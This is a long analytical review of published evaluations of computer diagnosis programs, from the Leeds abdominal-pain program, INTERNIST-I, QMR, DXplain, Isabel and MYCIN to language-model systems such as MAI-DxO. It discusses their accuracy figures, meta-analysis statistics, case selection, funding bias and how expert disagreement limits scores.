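Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the subject of a paper in *Science* on October 22, 2026, has to gather the information itself. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

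*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the test. The doctor or AI system first sees a short summary of the patient, then must ask questions and order tests. A separate language model reveals each finding only on request. In the DXplain and AMIE studies, by contrast, the language models received the whole case at once.

MAI-DxO uses one language model in five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs, and one checks the work. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 by itself focused on nerve disorders and missed the diagnosis. MAI-DxO identified the patient's past stomach surgery and low fruit intake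 and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

However, most of the progress seems to come from better language models rather than from the division into roles. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3, a later OpenAI model, scored 78.6%. Adding the five roles to o3 raised its score only to 80%, or to 85.5% in the most accurate and expensive setting. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports the same pattern in the 2026 results, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the best underlying models. Feldman and colleagues compared DXplain with GPT-4, which is older than any of these models.

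The doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists working alone, while in practice specialists or teams would handle such complex cases. The study also simulated its patients from written records. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with the system. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will test how well it sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms.

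General models also do well on more common illnesses. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (September 2026) compared doctors, a specialized medical system called Doctorina, and four general models on 150 primary care cases. The first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 57.0% of cases for doctors, 82.0% for Doctorina, and between 66.7% (Gemini) and 78.7% (Kimi) for the general models.

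Doctorina was right in 17 cases that Kimi missed, and Kimi was right in 12 that Doctorina missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the doctors' errors were near misses. When the researchers also accepted diagnoses on the reference list of alternatives, the doctors' score rose to 85.0% and Doctorina's to 97.3%.

### Weaker at listing the alternatives

Language models have been much less successful at producing a full differential diagnosis. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a test of 21 models on 29 cases revealed in stages. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis, but less than 40% on the final diagnosis. Rao said the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case", when little information is available.

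*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026) found a smaller gap. It tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases and let them request more information one item at a time. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis and 43.6% for weighing the alternatives. Newer models generally did better overall.

MAI-DxO's score of 83% is compatible with these results because it measures the diagnosis the system reaches after asking its questions and seeing the test results. A poor list at the start need not lower the score if the system corrects it using later findings, but it could still delay a real patient's treatment or lead to an unnecessary test.

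Another April 2026 study, by Brodeur and colleagues, seems harder to reconcile with Rao's. They tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on real emergency department cases, at three points between arrival and admission to hospital. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1 and concludes that such models may be especially useful early in care, when information is limited.

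Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with doctors, who also find the start of a case difficult, whereas the failure rates in Rao's study measure how often a model's answer fell short of the required one. A model can therefore leave out diagnoses it should have considered and still do better than the doctor on duty.

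## Typical accuracy levels across the evaluations

Researchers have reported overall accuracy from 15% to 98% for diagnosis programs. Much of that range comes from the choice of measure and cases, and two newer comparisons help show how much. Müller, Gangadharaiah and colleagues (2019), in *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*, ran DXplain, Isabel and their own program on 117 cases. Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*, tested Isabel and a program called Memem7 on cases from three sources.

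| Measure | Program | Year | Cases | Program's score | Doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Leeds | 1971 | 304 surgical admissions, abdominal pain | 91.8% | 79.6% |
| First choice | Leeds | 1977 | 1,196 emergency patients, abdominal pain | 65% | 65.6% |
| First choice | Leeds | 1986 | 5,739 patients, abdominal pain | 68.2% | 65.3%, with the program available |
| First choice | Leeds | 1989 | 6,962 Scottish patients, abdominal pain | 48–59% | 65% |
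| First choice | INTERNIST-I | 1982 | 43 diagnoses in 19 published hospital cases | 58% | 65% (clinicians), 81% (discussants) |
| First choice | Nine ECG programs | 1991 | 1,220 ECGs | 69.7% (median) | 76.3% (median) |
| First choice | QMR | 1999 | 154 hospital admissions | 23% | – |
| First choice | DXplain, Isabel | 2019 | 117 published and exam cases | 33%, 15% | – |
| First five | QMR | 1994 | 105 difficult cases | 35% | – |
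| First five | QMR | 1999 | 154 hospital admissions | 36–40% | – |
| First five | QMR, Iliad | 2003 | 25 emergency patients | 32%, 36% | – |
| First five | DXplain | 2025 | 36 difficult cases | 39% | – |
| First ten | QMR, Iliad | 2003 | 25 emergency patients | 44%, 51% | – |
| First ten | Isabel, Memem7 | 2022 | 50 published hospital cases | 68%, 56% | 28% |
| Anywhere on the list | Four programs | 1994 | 105 difficult cases | 52–71% | – |
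| Anywhere on the list | QMR | 1999 | 154 hospital admissions | 65% | – |
| Anywhere on the list | QMR, Iliad | 2003 | 25 emergency patients | 52%, 72% | – |
| First 25 | DXplain | 2025 | 36 difficult cases | 72% | – |

Only rows with the same measure are comparable. QMR, for example, scored both 23% and 65% on the same Calgary patients.

Programs that chose among a few categories usually put the right one first in half to three quarters of cases. The exception was the 1971 trial in Leeds, at 91.8%. Programs for general medicine put the right diagnosis first in 15% to 33% of cases. INTERNIST-I reached 58%, but the Pittsburgh group had removed every case with a major diagnosis that was not in the program's knowledge base.

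Three programs tested on four sets of patients had top-five rates of 32% to 40%. QMR reached 93% on 27 published conferences, but in that test the user entered every result eventually known about the patient. A top-five rate of about three or four in ten seems typical for a general program working from less complete information.

Few doctors' scores are available for comparison with the general programs. In direct comparisons, the program was clearly more accurate than doctors in Leeds in 1971, about as accurate there in 1977, and less accurate in Scotland. The typical ECG program was also less accurate than the typical cardiologist.

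Riches and colleagues give separate comprehensiveness scores for the four programs in the 1994 comparison. Meditel listed 39% of the diagnoses the experts thought worth considering, DXplain 38%, QMR 30% and Iliad 27%. Isabel later scored 87% on this measure, but it was tested on children's cases.

### The pooled retrieval rate of 70%

Riches and colleagues searched 16 databases and found 36 articles on general diagnosis programs. They excluded programs for a single disease or specialty, so their averages leave out the Leeds and ECG results. They averaged 38 retrieval rates, both overall and for each of the main programs. The overall average was 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%.

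| Program | Pooled retrieval rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 89% | 83–94% |
| Meditel | 81% | 74–88% |
| DXplain | 68% | 57–79% |
| QMR | 64% | 55–73% |
| Iliad | 62% | 38–86% |

This table is a poor guide to which program was best, because each average comes from different patients. Isabel is 21 points ahead of DXplain, but the two tied when *Differential Diagnosis Generators* tested them on the same 20 cases. Half of the ten Isabel evaluations in the review used children's cases, while none of the DXplain evaluations did. Isabel's lead over the older programs does not seem to come from listing more diagnoses, since it averaged 13 per case in one study and 30 in another, fewer than Meditel or QMR.

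Few of the studies reported where the correct diagnosis ranked on the program's list. Riches and colleagues found two rates for how often it came first, 23% for QMR and 28% for RECONSIDER, and four for how often it was in the top ten: 78% for Isabel, 68% for RECONSIDER, 51% for Iliad and 44% for QMR. The 68% probably excludes the lists on which RECONSIDER missed the diagnosis, because only 61% of all its lists had the diagnosis in the first 40.

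### What an I-squared of 97% means

Two studies of the same program will rarely get identical results, because each tests a limited number of cases. I-squared estimates how much of the variation between studies is left after allowing for this kind of chance. Its calculation starts from a number called Q, which adds up how far each result lies from the average, relative to that result's own margin of error. If only chance separated the 38 results, Q would be about 37. Riches and colleagues got 1,414:

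I² = (1,414 − 37) / 1,414 = 0.97, or 97%

Almost all the variation therefore reflects real differences between the studies, such as harder cases, different programs or more generous scoring rules. I-squared does not measure the size of those differences. Very large studies have such small margins of error that a gap of two or three percentage points can produce a high I-squared.

Accuracy varied widely across the 38 results. The lowest rate was 25%, for a program called PEPID, and the highest was 98%, for a Spanish program that Riches and colleagues say was tested on only five cases. Eleven results were below 60% and 13 were above 80%, so only 14 were within ten points of the average.

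The interval of 63% to 77% describes uncertainty about the average, so a hospital could not rely on it to predict how well a program would do on its own patients. The interval narrows as researchers add studies, even if hospitals go on getting very different results. When most of the variation comes from differences between studies, multiplying the interval's margin by the square root of the number of results gives a rough idea of the spread. Here, 7 points times 6.2 is about 43 points, so the next study could plausibly find anything from 27% to 100%.

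### Case selection and funding

Riches and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be particularly high in how researchers chose their cases. Many had not chosen them at random or had excluded patients without good reason. Only three of the 36 studies used a program in real time. In three studies, programs did worse on harder cases, where a doctor is most likely to want help.

The reviewers were also concerned that some makers had helped pay for tests of their own programs, so they added commercial funding to the standard checklist they used to rate the studies. It was often unclear from the papers whether an employee of the maker or an independent doctor had entered the findings. This matters because someone who knows a program's vocabulary well can probably get better results from it.

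Leaving out the studies with the worst quality ratings lowered the average only from 70% to 68%, and I-squared was still 93%, so poor quality, at least as the reviewers rated it, does not explain why the results disagreed. The reviewers found no significant sign that unfavorable studies had gone unpublished, although one test came very close to the usual threshold.

The average for all programs then on sale, including the weaker PEPID and Diagnosis Pro, was 74%. In their discussion, Riches and colleagues give a higher average of 81% for programs still on sale, but that figure covers only the two most common ones.

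### Programs against clinicians

Seven of the studies compared a program's retrieval rate with that of doctors or, in one study, students. The pooled difference was 0.12 standard deviations in the programs' favor, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 0.30 in the clinicians' favor to 0.53 in the programs' favor.

If clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in 50% of cases, a difference of 0.12 would put the program at about 55%, with an interval from 37% to 72%. The seven studies therefore could not rule out that programs were much worse or much better than clinicians. Riches and colleagues write that programs were "as likely as clinicians" to include the correct diagnosis, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support.

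The results of the seven studies were also inconsistent, with an I-squared of 72%. In one study, interns and chief residents were more accurate than QMR. Isabel got the best result of any program, but that study used only three cases and compared Isabel with medical students.

### Several programs on the same cases

*Differential Diagnosis Generators* compared diagnosis programs on 20 cases, without outside funding and with medical students entering the findings. That was too few cases to reliably separate the two highest-scoring programs from Diagnosis Pro. DXplain, one of the top two, averaged 3.45 out of five (95% interval 2.63 to 4.27), and Diagnosis Pro averaged 2.65 (1.75 to 3.55). PEPID's average of 1.70 is harder to attribute to chance.

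Müller and colleagues used more cases and recorded the position of the correct diagnosis. Six medical practitioners entered findings that other evaluators had extracted from the case reports. The researchers' own program, Doknosis, used a knowledge base first intended for health workers in Mozambique and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Source of cases | Doknosis: first, first 20 | DXplain: first, first 20 | Isabel: first, first 20 |
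|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (24) | 8%, 50% | 21%, 58% | 4%, 50% |
| Questions for medical students (43) | 28%, 42% | 23%, 47% | 14%, 37% |
| Mostly fevers and tropical disease (50) | 50%, 92% | 48%, 76% | 22%, 70% |
| All cases (117) | 33%, 65% | 33%, 62% | 15%, 54% |

Doknosis scored slightly higher overall because of the cases in tropical medicine, the field it was designed for. On the other 67 cases, it listed the correct diagnosis among its first 20 in 45%, compared with 51% for DXplain. The choice of cases also had a large effect on DXplain's results. With the same users and scoring rule, it ranked the correct diagnosis first more than twice as often in the tropical cases as in the journal cases.

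Fritz and colleagues found that even the ranking of two programs could depend on the cases used to test them. They used 170 cases with a reference diagnosis and counted only the first ten diagnoses each program gave.

| Source of cases | Isabel | Memem7 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from doctors in Afghanistan (74) | 30% | 54% |
| A German-language online forum for doctors (46) | 74% | 33% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (50) | 68% | 56% |
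| All cases (170) | 53% | 49% |

The Afghan doctors had sent their cases to a service for pathologists, so many of the findings described cells and tissue. Memem7's developers had concentrated on pathology, and Fritz and colleagues think its vocabulary suited these cases better. The forum cases had a weak reference diagnosis, the one most doctors in the discussion favored.

Both programs found the correct diagnosis in only 46 cases. At least one found it in 127, or 75%, though a doctor would have had to read up to 20 suggestions to benefit.

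The two doctors who tried the 50 journal cases identified 28% of the diagnoses, fewer than either program did. Fritz and colleagues describe these doctors as non-experts. Both doctors also co-wrote the study, and one had helped develop Memem7, so the result is weak evidence of how the programs would compare with independent specialists.

### High scores for Meditel and Isabel

Meditel and Isabel have some of the highest reported scores. Waxman and Worley tested Meditel on cases from clinicopathological conferences and on consecutive patients admitted with undiagnosed illnesses, and reported that it listed the correct diagnosis in 80% to 90% of cases. According to Riches and colleagues, the correct diagnosis ranked about tenth on average in this evaluation, so a doctor would often have had to read well down the list to find it.

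Isabel's maker has reported even better results. *Accuracy of a Machine Learning Based Ddx Generator* (Maude, 2017), a conference abstract from the company, describes 563 cases of diagnostic error collected from case reports, journals and press articles. The cases averaged six clinical features each. Isabel listed the correct diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 74% of cases, its first five in 87% and its first ten in 98%. Maude does not mention blinding the people who prepared the cases to the diagnosis, and someone who knows the answer can easily leave misleading details out of a summary.

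Other researchers, using the same cut-off of ten, got much lower figures:

- Ramnarayan, Cronje and colleagues (2007), in *Validation of a diagnostic reminder system in emergency medicine*, tested Isabel on patients from three emergency departments. Its top-ten rate was 78%, although Fritz and colleagues quote a figure of 95% from the same study.
- Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, used 201 cases, mostly from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Isabel's top-ten rate was 65%.
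- Fritz and colleagues got 53% across their three sources.

*Cracking the code* (Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues, 2025) tested Isabel on 100 patients with suspected rare diseases at a hospital in Bonn, Germany. The researchers gave Isabel the same information as a conference of specialists, without first selecting the relevant findings. Isabel's first ten suggestions included at least one of the specialists' suggestions for 34 patients. The researchers could not find out which diagnoses later proved correct, so this 34% measures agreement with the specialists and may understate or overstate Isabel's accuracy.

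Isabel Healthcare's *DDx Generator*, a web page about accuracy studies, states that Isabel generally lists the correct diagnosis in 95% of cases. The page cites the study by Bridges and colleagues among its evidence, but in that study Isabel listed the correct diagnosis in 175 of the 201 cases, or 87%, compared with 164 for ChatGPT-4. Among the first ten suggestions, ChatGPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases and Isabel in 65%.

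Researchers were not always clearly independent of the programs' makers. Ramnarayan led five of the ten Isabel evaluations that Riches and colleagues list. In a 2006 paper, Ramnarayan and colleagues disclosed that Ramnarayan advised the company part-time, that another author was its clinical director, and that both held shares in it. They had done that study while a charity was still providing Isabel for free.

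### Did accuracy rise over time?

The top-five rate, which several studies reported, has not clearly risen over time. QMR scored 35% in 1994 and DXplain scored 39% in 2025, but they were tested on different sets of difficult cases, and chance could easily produce a four-point gap. DXplain's task was harder in one respect, because it had to rank about four times as many diseases.

General programs did not steadily improve at ranking the correct diagnosis first, either. QMR did so in 23% of the Calgary cases in 1999. Twenty years later, in the cases used by Müller and colleagues, DXplain did so in 33% and Isabel in 15%. DXplain's lead over QMR could come entirely from the tropical cases, since it ranked the correct diagnosis first in only about 22% of the others.

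These evaluations don't reliably show whether the programs improved over time, because none ran an old and a new version of the same program on the same patients. Isabel had a pooled retrieval rate of 89%, compared with 64% for QMR, but Meditel, a much older program than Isabel, averaged 81%.

Language models have since scored higher. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, DXplain ranked the correct diagnosis first 21% of the time in 2019, and AMIE did so 29% of the time in 2025. MAI-DxO, which could ask questions and order tests, scored 83% in 2026.

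## Why programs often fell short of expert clinicians

To explain why a program scored below an expert, a cause has to lower the program's accuracy more than the expert's. Some of the commonly cited causes do this. Others, such as a shortage of test results, make diagnosis harder for doctors as well as programs, or come from how researchers chose the cases and the standard for judging accuracy.

### Diseases missing from the knowledge base

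A program cannot suggest a disease that is not in its knowledge base. Its success rate is therefore the product of two figures:

success rate = coverage × success rate on covered cases

For QMR in Calgary, with the first doctor's entries, this gives 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.40, the 40% top-five rate.

Poor ranking lowered QMR's success rate far more than missing diseases did. If QMR had covered every disease, and had done as well on the new ones as on the old, it would have listed the correct diagnosis among its first five in only 45% of cases. Even that figure is optimistic, because the added diseases would compete for the same five places. QMR already covered the correct diagnosis in 89% of cases, so always ranking it among the first five in those cases would have raised the success rate to that level.

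Coverage mattered more in rural Norway, where the Leeds program had no category for 18% of patients. If it had covered 97% of patients, as it did in Leeds, it would have scored about 63% in Norway instead of 53%, close to the doctors' 65%.

Diseases absent from the knowledge base can explain a gap for some programs and patients, but they don't explain the misses in two other evaluations, where the knowledge base contained every correct diagnosis. INTERNIST-I missed 18 of 43 diagnoses, while the invited discussants missed eight. DXplain missed nine of 36 in 2025.

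### Counting the same evidence twice

The shortcut version of Bayes' theorem assumes that findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, those with one finding are no more likely than the others to have another. In the appendicitis example, a finding four times as common in appendicitis as in the competing diagnoses raised the probability of appendicitis from 28% to 61%.

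Suppose that finding is tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen, and the form also has a box for pain when the doctor presses there. The two boxes record the same observation, so every patient who has one finding has the other. The second tick adds no information and the probability should stay at 61%. But the program multiplies the odds by four again:

0.39 × 4 × 4 = 6.2, and 6.2 / 7.2 = 86%

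Of the 1,000 people in the example, 276 had the first finding, and 168 of those had appendicitis. All 276 also had the second finding, so the share with appendicitis is still 168 out of 276, or 61%. The program wrongly calculates as if only 60% of the 168 with appendicitis and 15% of the other 108 had the second finding. That would leave about 117 people, 101 of them with appendicitis, or 86%.

Real findings usually overlap only partly, so the error is smaller. It also affects the percentages more than the ranking. If appendicitis already ranked first, counting its evidence twice leaves it there.

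A program that counts the same evidence twice ranks the wrong disease first when the repeated evidence outweighs stronger evidence for another disease. Suppose two diseases start out equally likely, one finding favors the first disease by four to one, and another favors the second by ten to one. The second disease is more likely, but a program that counts the first finding twice favors the first disease by 16 to 10.

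The Leeds program made this simplifying assumption and still ranked the right category first for 91.8% of patients in 1971, so a program that makes it can still be accurate. Miller and colleagues traced some of INTERNIST-I's errors to its scoring method, but they found more errors in which the program had attributed a finding to the wrong cause.

An experiment with MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on antibiotics, also suggests that exact numbers can matter less than expected. MYCIN's rules included numbers for how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion. *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account by MYCIN's developers, reports that Clancey and Cooper varied these numbers widely and the program's decisions hardly changed. Exact numbers may matter more in diagnosis. One antibiotic can treat several kinds of bacteria, so MYCIN could misjudge which was most likely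 and still choose the same drug. The Leeds program became significantly less accurate when its developers replaced real frequencies with doctors' estimates.

### What the user enters

Users of INTERNIST-I, QMR and DXplain had to translate each case into the program's fixed vocabulary. This step can put the program at a disadvantage compared with a doctor who reads the case as written.

The choice of findings had a fairly small effect on total scores, even though doctors often disagree about which findings matter. When Feldman and colleagues entered every finding instead of only the relevant ones, DXplain listed two more correct diagnoses without laboratory results and three more with them. The two Calgary doctors also had similar totals with QMR.

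The user's choice of which findings to enter may affect which patients the program diagnoses correctly. RECONSIDER often ranked the right disease high with one user's findings but ranked it low or missed it with another's. A doctor who consults a program once gets only the list based on the findings entered that time.

A fixed vocabulary also makes it hard to express uncertainty. INTERNIST-I recorded each finding as present, absent or unknown. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* gives the example of a patient who may have brucellosis, an infection people can catch from raw milk, but is unsure whether the milk they drank was pasteurized. A doctor can treat that answer as weak evidence, but an INTERNIST-I user had to enter it as a yes or a no, or leave it out.

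Language models avoid the translation, but neither GPT-4 nor Gemini found more diagnoses than DXplain on the 36 cases from the 1999 trial. Translation could still do harm, because the systems also differed in many other ways.

### Knowledge of time

The Pittsburgh group blamed some of INTERNIST-I's errors on its inability to follow the order of events. In *A Temporal Analysis of QMR*, Aliferis, Cooper and colleagues (1996) thought the evidence for this was weak because it came from only three of 19 cases. The true share could have been from 2% to 47%, and the Pittsburgh group had picked unusually difficult cases.

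Of QMR's 4,431 findings, 776 (17.5%) involved time, such as a history of a disease or a drug taken before the illness began. Only about one in 18 of these mentioned a unit such as hours or days. QMR could not work out that one event came before another, but a user who had worked it out could often enter the result.

QMR had no way to express some details in hospital records, such as whether a symptom had come and gone over a certain period or which findings were new. Aliferis and colleagues thought that most of these details concerned treatment or explained a doctor's actions, and that leaving them out would therefore not have made a correct diagnosis less likely.

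Aliferis and colleagues compared patients whose records contained a lot of information about time with patients whose records contained less. The ideal test would have been to run one program with and without its knowledge of time, but no program for general medicine allowed this.

One study of QMR started with 105 consecutive patients admitted to a university hospital in Pittsburgh. It excluded 35, for instance because the disease was not in the knowledge base or the case was not a straightforward diagnostic problem. The study divided each patient's history and physical examination into small pieces of information and calculated the share that involved time. QMR succeeded if the main discharge diagnosis, or one clinically close to it, appeared anywhere on its list.

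The odds that QMR was right were 0.70 times as high for patients with more information about time as for the other patients, with a plausible range of 0.27 to 1.83. If QMR had been right for 60% of the other patients, it would have been right for about 51% of those with more information about time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

Aliferis and colleagues concluded that QMR's simplified handling of time did not reduce its accuracy, but their figures do not support such a firm conclusion. They calculated a 76% probability that QMR's odds of success were lower in cases in which time played a large part, and about a 25% probability that the odds were less than half as high. Several of the researchers had worked on QMR.

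*A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* argues that time is important in diagnosis, since doctors classify illnesses as acute, subacute or chronic. But it concedes that it is hard to estimate how often the course of an illness decides the diagnosis.

### Anatomy, severity and several diseases at once

Aliferis and colleagues also compared cases by other features that might make diagnosis harder. An odds ratio below 1 means QMR did worse when the feature was present or more pronounced.

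| Feature of the case | Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More information about time | 0.70 | 0.27–1.83 |
| Rarer main diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.26–1.94 |
| Longer case description | 0.60 | 0.23–1.57 |
| More than one disease | 0.54 | 0.05–6.25 |
| More information about location in the body | 2.36 | 0.89–6.23 |
| More statements expressing uncertainty | 3.06 | 1.15–8.13 |

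Doctors often reason from anatomy. Miller gives the example of neurologists, who first work out where the damage is and then look for its cause. QMR lacked anatomical knowledge, but it seems to have done better, if anything, on cases with a lot of information about location. This suggests that the lack of anatomical knowledge did not cause many of its failures. It doesn't rule that out, though, because precise information about location can also make a case easier.

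The result for uncertainty is more surprising, because vague information should make diagnosis harder. The researchers examined eight features, and even if none had a real effect, there would be roughly a one in three chance of at least one result this striking.

The estimate for patients with more than one disease is too imprecise to be useful. There is still reason to think that multiple diseases widen the gap between INTERNIST-I and the discussants, because a full diagnosis requires finding all of them. INTERNIST-I found 58% of the major diagnoses and the discussants found 81%, a difference of 23 percentage points. If those rates applied to each disease independently, INTERNIST-I would fully diagnose 34% of patients with two diseases (0.58 × 0.58) and the discussants 66%, a difference of 32 points.

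The study did not measure severity, so the evidence on it is still the two INTERNIST-I errors that the Pittsburgh group described. Sutton complained more broadly that the Leeds program lacked "common sense". That may well be true, but it does not name a specific kind of knowledge whose effect researchers could measure.

### A new group of patients

A program's numbers may be accurate for the patients they came from but wrong for others. If a hospital moves the program in the appendicitis example to a department where only 10% of patients have the disease, the program will still give a probability of 61% when the true probability is 31%.

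The hospital could correct this by changing the starting probability. But people in an emergency department may also be at an earlier stage of the illness, when typical signs are less common. If the finding occurs in only 40% of patients with appendicitis and still in 15% of the others, it should multiply the odds by 2.7 instead of four, and the true probability is about 23%. The hospital would have to collect new frequencies for every finding to correct this error as well.

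Doctors also find unfamiliar patients harder to diagnose, but they can adjust as they go. In Leeds, the program's accuracy was 27 percentage points lower in the emergency department in 1977 than on the surgical ward in 1971. The doctors' was only 14 points lower, even though the emergency doctors were different people and generally more junior. A change of patients is therefore one of the better-supported reasons for a program to lose its advantage.

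### Hard cases and early information

Difficult cases lower everyone's score. They can also widen the gap between a program and doctors, depending on which doctors researchers choose for comparison. INTERNIST-I was seven percentage points behind the clinicians who had treated the patients, but 23 points behind the doctors who discussed the cases.

QMR included the correct diagnosis in its top five about as often for the ordinary Calgary admissions as for the difficult cases of 1994. However, the Calgary doctors entered only the information available at the start, which could have offset the benefit of easier cases.

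DXplain found fewer diagnoses without laboratory results, but doctors are also at a disadvantage without them. A program's low score on first-visit information is evidence that it was less accurate than doctors only if the doctors also had to diagnose from that information.

### MYCIN and a standard set by experts

In some evaluations, experts' opinions decided what counted as a good answer. MYCIN's developers faced this problem because doctors often have to prescribe antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the cause of an infection, and several treatments may be reasonable.

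MYCIN's developers counted its advice as correct if experts agreed with it. They decided against judging it by the organism that the laboratory eventually found. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that MYCIN might choose drugs for the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory might then find a fifth that no expert had expected. The patient's recovery was also an unreliable guide, since some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite the wrong one.

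The first two studies concerned bacteremia (bacteria in the blood). Shortliffe reported the first in 1974. Five Stanford specialists assessed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases. Each ran one case on the program and read printouts of the other 14. Their approval rating was just under 75%.

Critics pointed out that the evaluators came from Stanford, where the program was developed. Bacteria resist different drugs in different regions, and doctors' prescribing habits differ too, so approval at Stanford might not carry over to other hospitals. For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the developers recruited five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere, and gave them the charts of 15 patients. The developers had improved the program considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

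MYCIN's developers were disappointed because they had wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before doctors used it on patients. But they had not asked the evaluators to rate any human doctor, so they did not know whether 90% was achievable. The evaluators knew the advice came from a computer, and some seemed to judge it more strictly for that reason. One objected that a computer could not sense how sick a patient was.

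The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The cases included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. The researchers summarized each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summary without changing the program.

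Five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow (a more junior specialist), a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same summaries. They could consult any reference and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, which arrived in random order and a standard format. The specialists did not know who had written them or that a computer had taken part. They wrote down the treatment they would give, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, and either of the first two categories counted as approval.

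| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable | Cases with majority approval, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
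| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best faculty specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better, but they suggest it was at least in the same range as the Stanford specialists, who averaged 55.5%.

MYCIN also avoided unnecessary drugs. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable cause either, but they used two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

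In three cases, MYCIN failed to win a majority of the eight evaluators because it prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, four evaluators had chosen penicillin themselves, while the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. Both groups had recognized the disease but disagreed about how cautious to be.

MYCIN's earlier 75% is comparable to 70% in the third study, which used blind judging, rather than to the 65%, because *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the 75% as the share of cases in which a majority approved. The difference is negligible with so few cases, and the studies covered different diseases. Blinding did not raise MYCIN's score. The interpretation changed because the human prescribers' ratings showed that a score of about 70% was good.

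Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's result to its detailed, current knowledge of meningitis and its systematic approach. In one case, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent journals. These explanations are plausible, but Yu and colleagues did not test them.

### How disagreement among judges limits a score

When experts disagree about which treatments are acceptable, nobody can satisfy them all. Suppose eight judges assess three cases, and the most popular treatment is acceptable to all eight in the first case, six in the second and four in the third. The highest possible score is then 18 approvals out of 24, or 75%, which a prescriber would get by choosing the most popular treatment every time.

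The MYCIN evaluators often disagreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59% of the time. About 54% of their 800 ratings were approvals. Two people approving prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the evaluators agreed only about nine percentage points more often than expected by chance. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than two-thirds of the evaluators gave the same verdict.

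Some of the disagreement came from carelessness or confusion. In 15 ratings, an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended. In another 22, an evaluator gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient. The developers suspected that differences in dose had influenced some of these ratings, although they had told the evaluators to consider only the choice of drug. But these inconsistencies made up less than 5% of all ratings, so most of the disagreement was genuine.

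The developers then used the evaluators' recommendations to estimate what an expert could score. When an evaluator had recommended the same treatment as one of the prescribers, the other evaluators' ratings of that treatment could be applied to the evaluator too. By this measure the evaluators averaged 69.9%. MYCIN's 65% was therefore 35 points below a perfect score but about five points below the average national expert.

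Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to MYCIN. Half of the evaluators scored higher than MYCIN, but they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before settling on their own, while the prescribers had no list to remind them of other options.

Disagreement among judges can also hide a real gap in skill. If judges agree with one another no more than half the time, every prescriber will score close to 50% whatever their ability, and a weak program could seem as good as an expert. In the MYCIN study the student came last by a clear margin, so the ratings could detect large differences in skill, but they might have missed smaller ones.

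The same limits apply when experts set the standard for judging diagnosis programs, as they did for comprehensiveness and relevance in the 1994 comparison. INTERNIST-I's misses are harder to dismiss because pathologists had confirmed most of the diagnoses.

### Where programs matched or beat doctors

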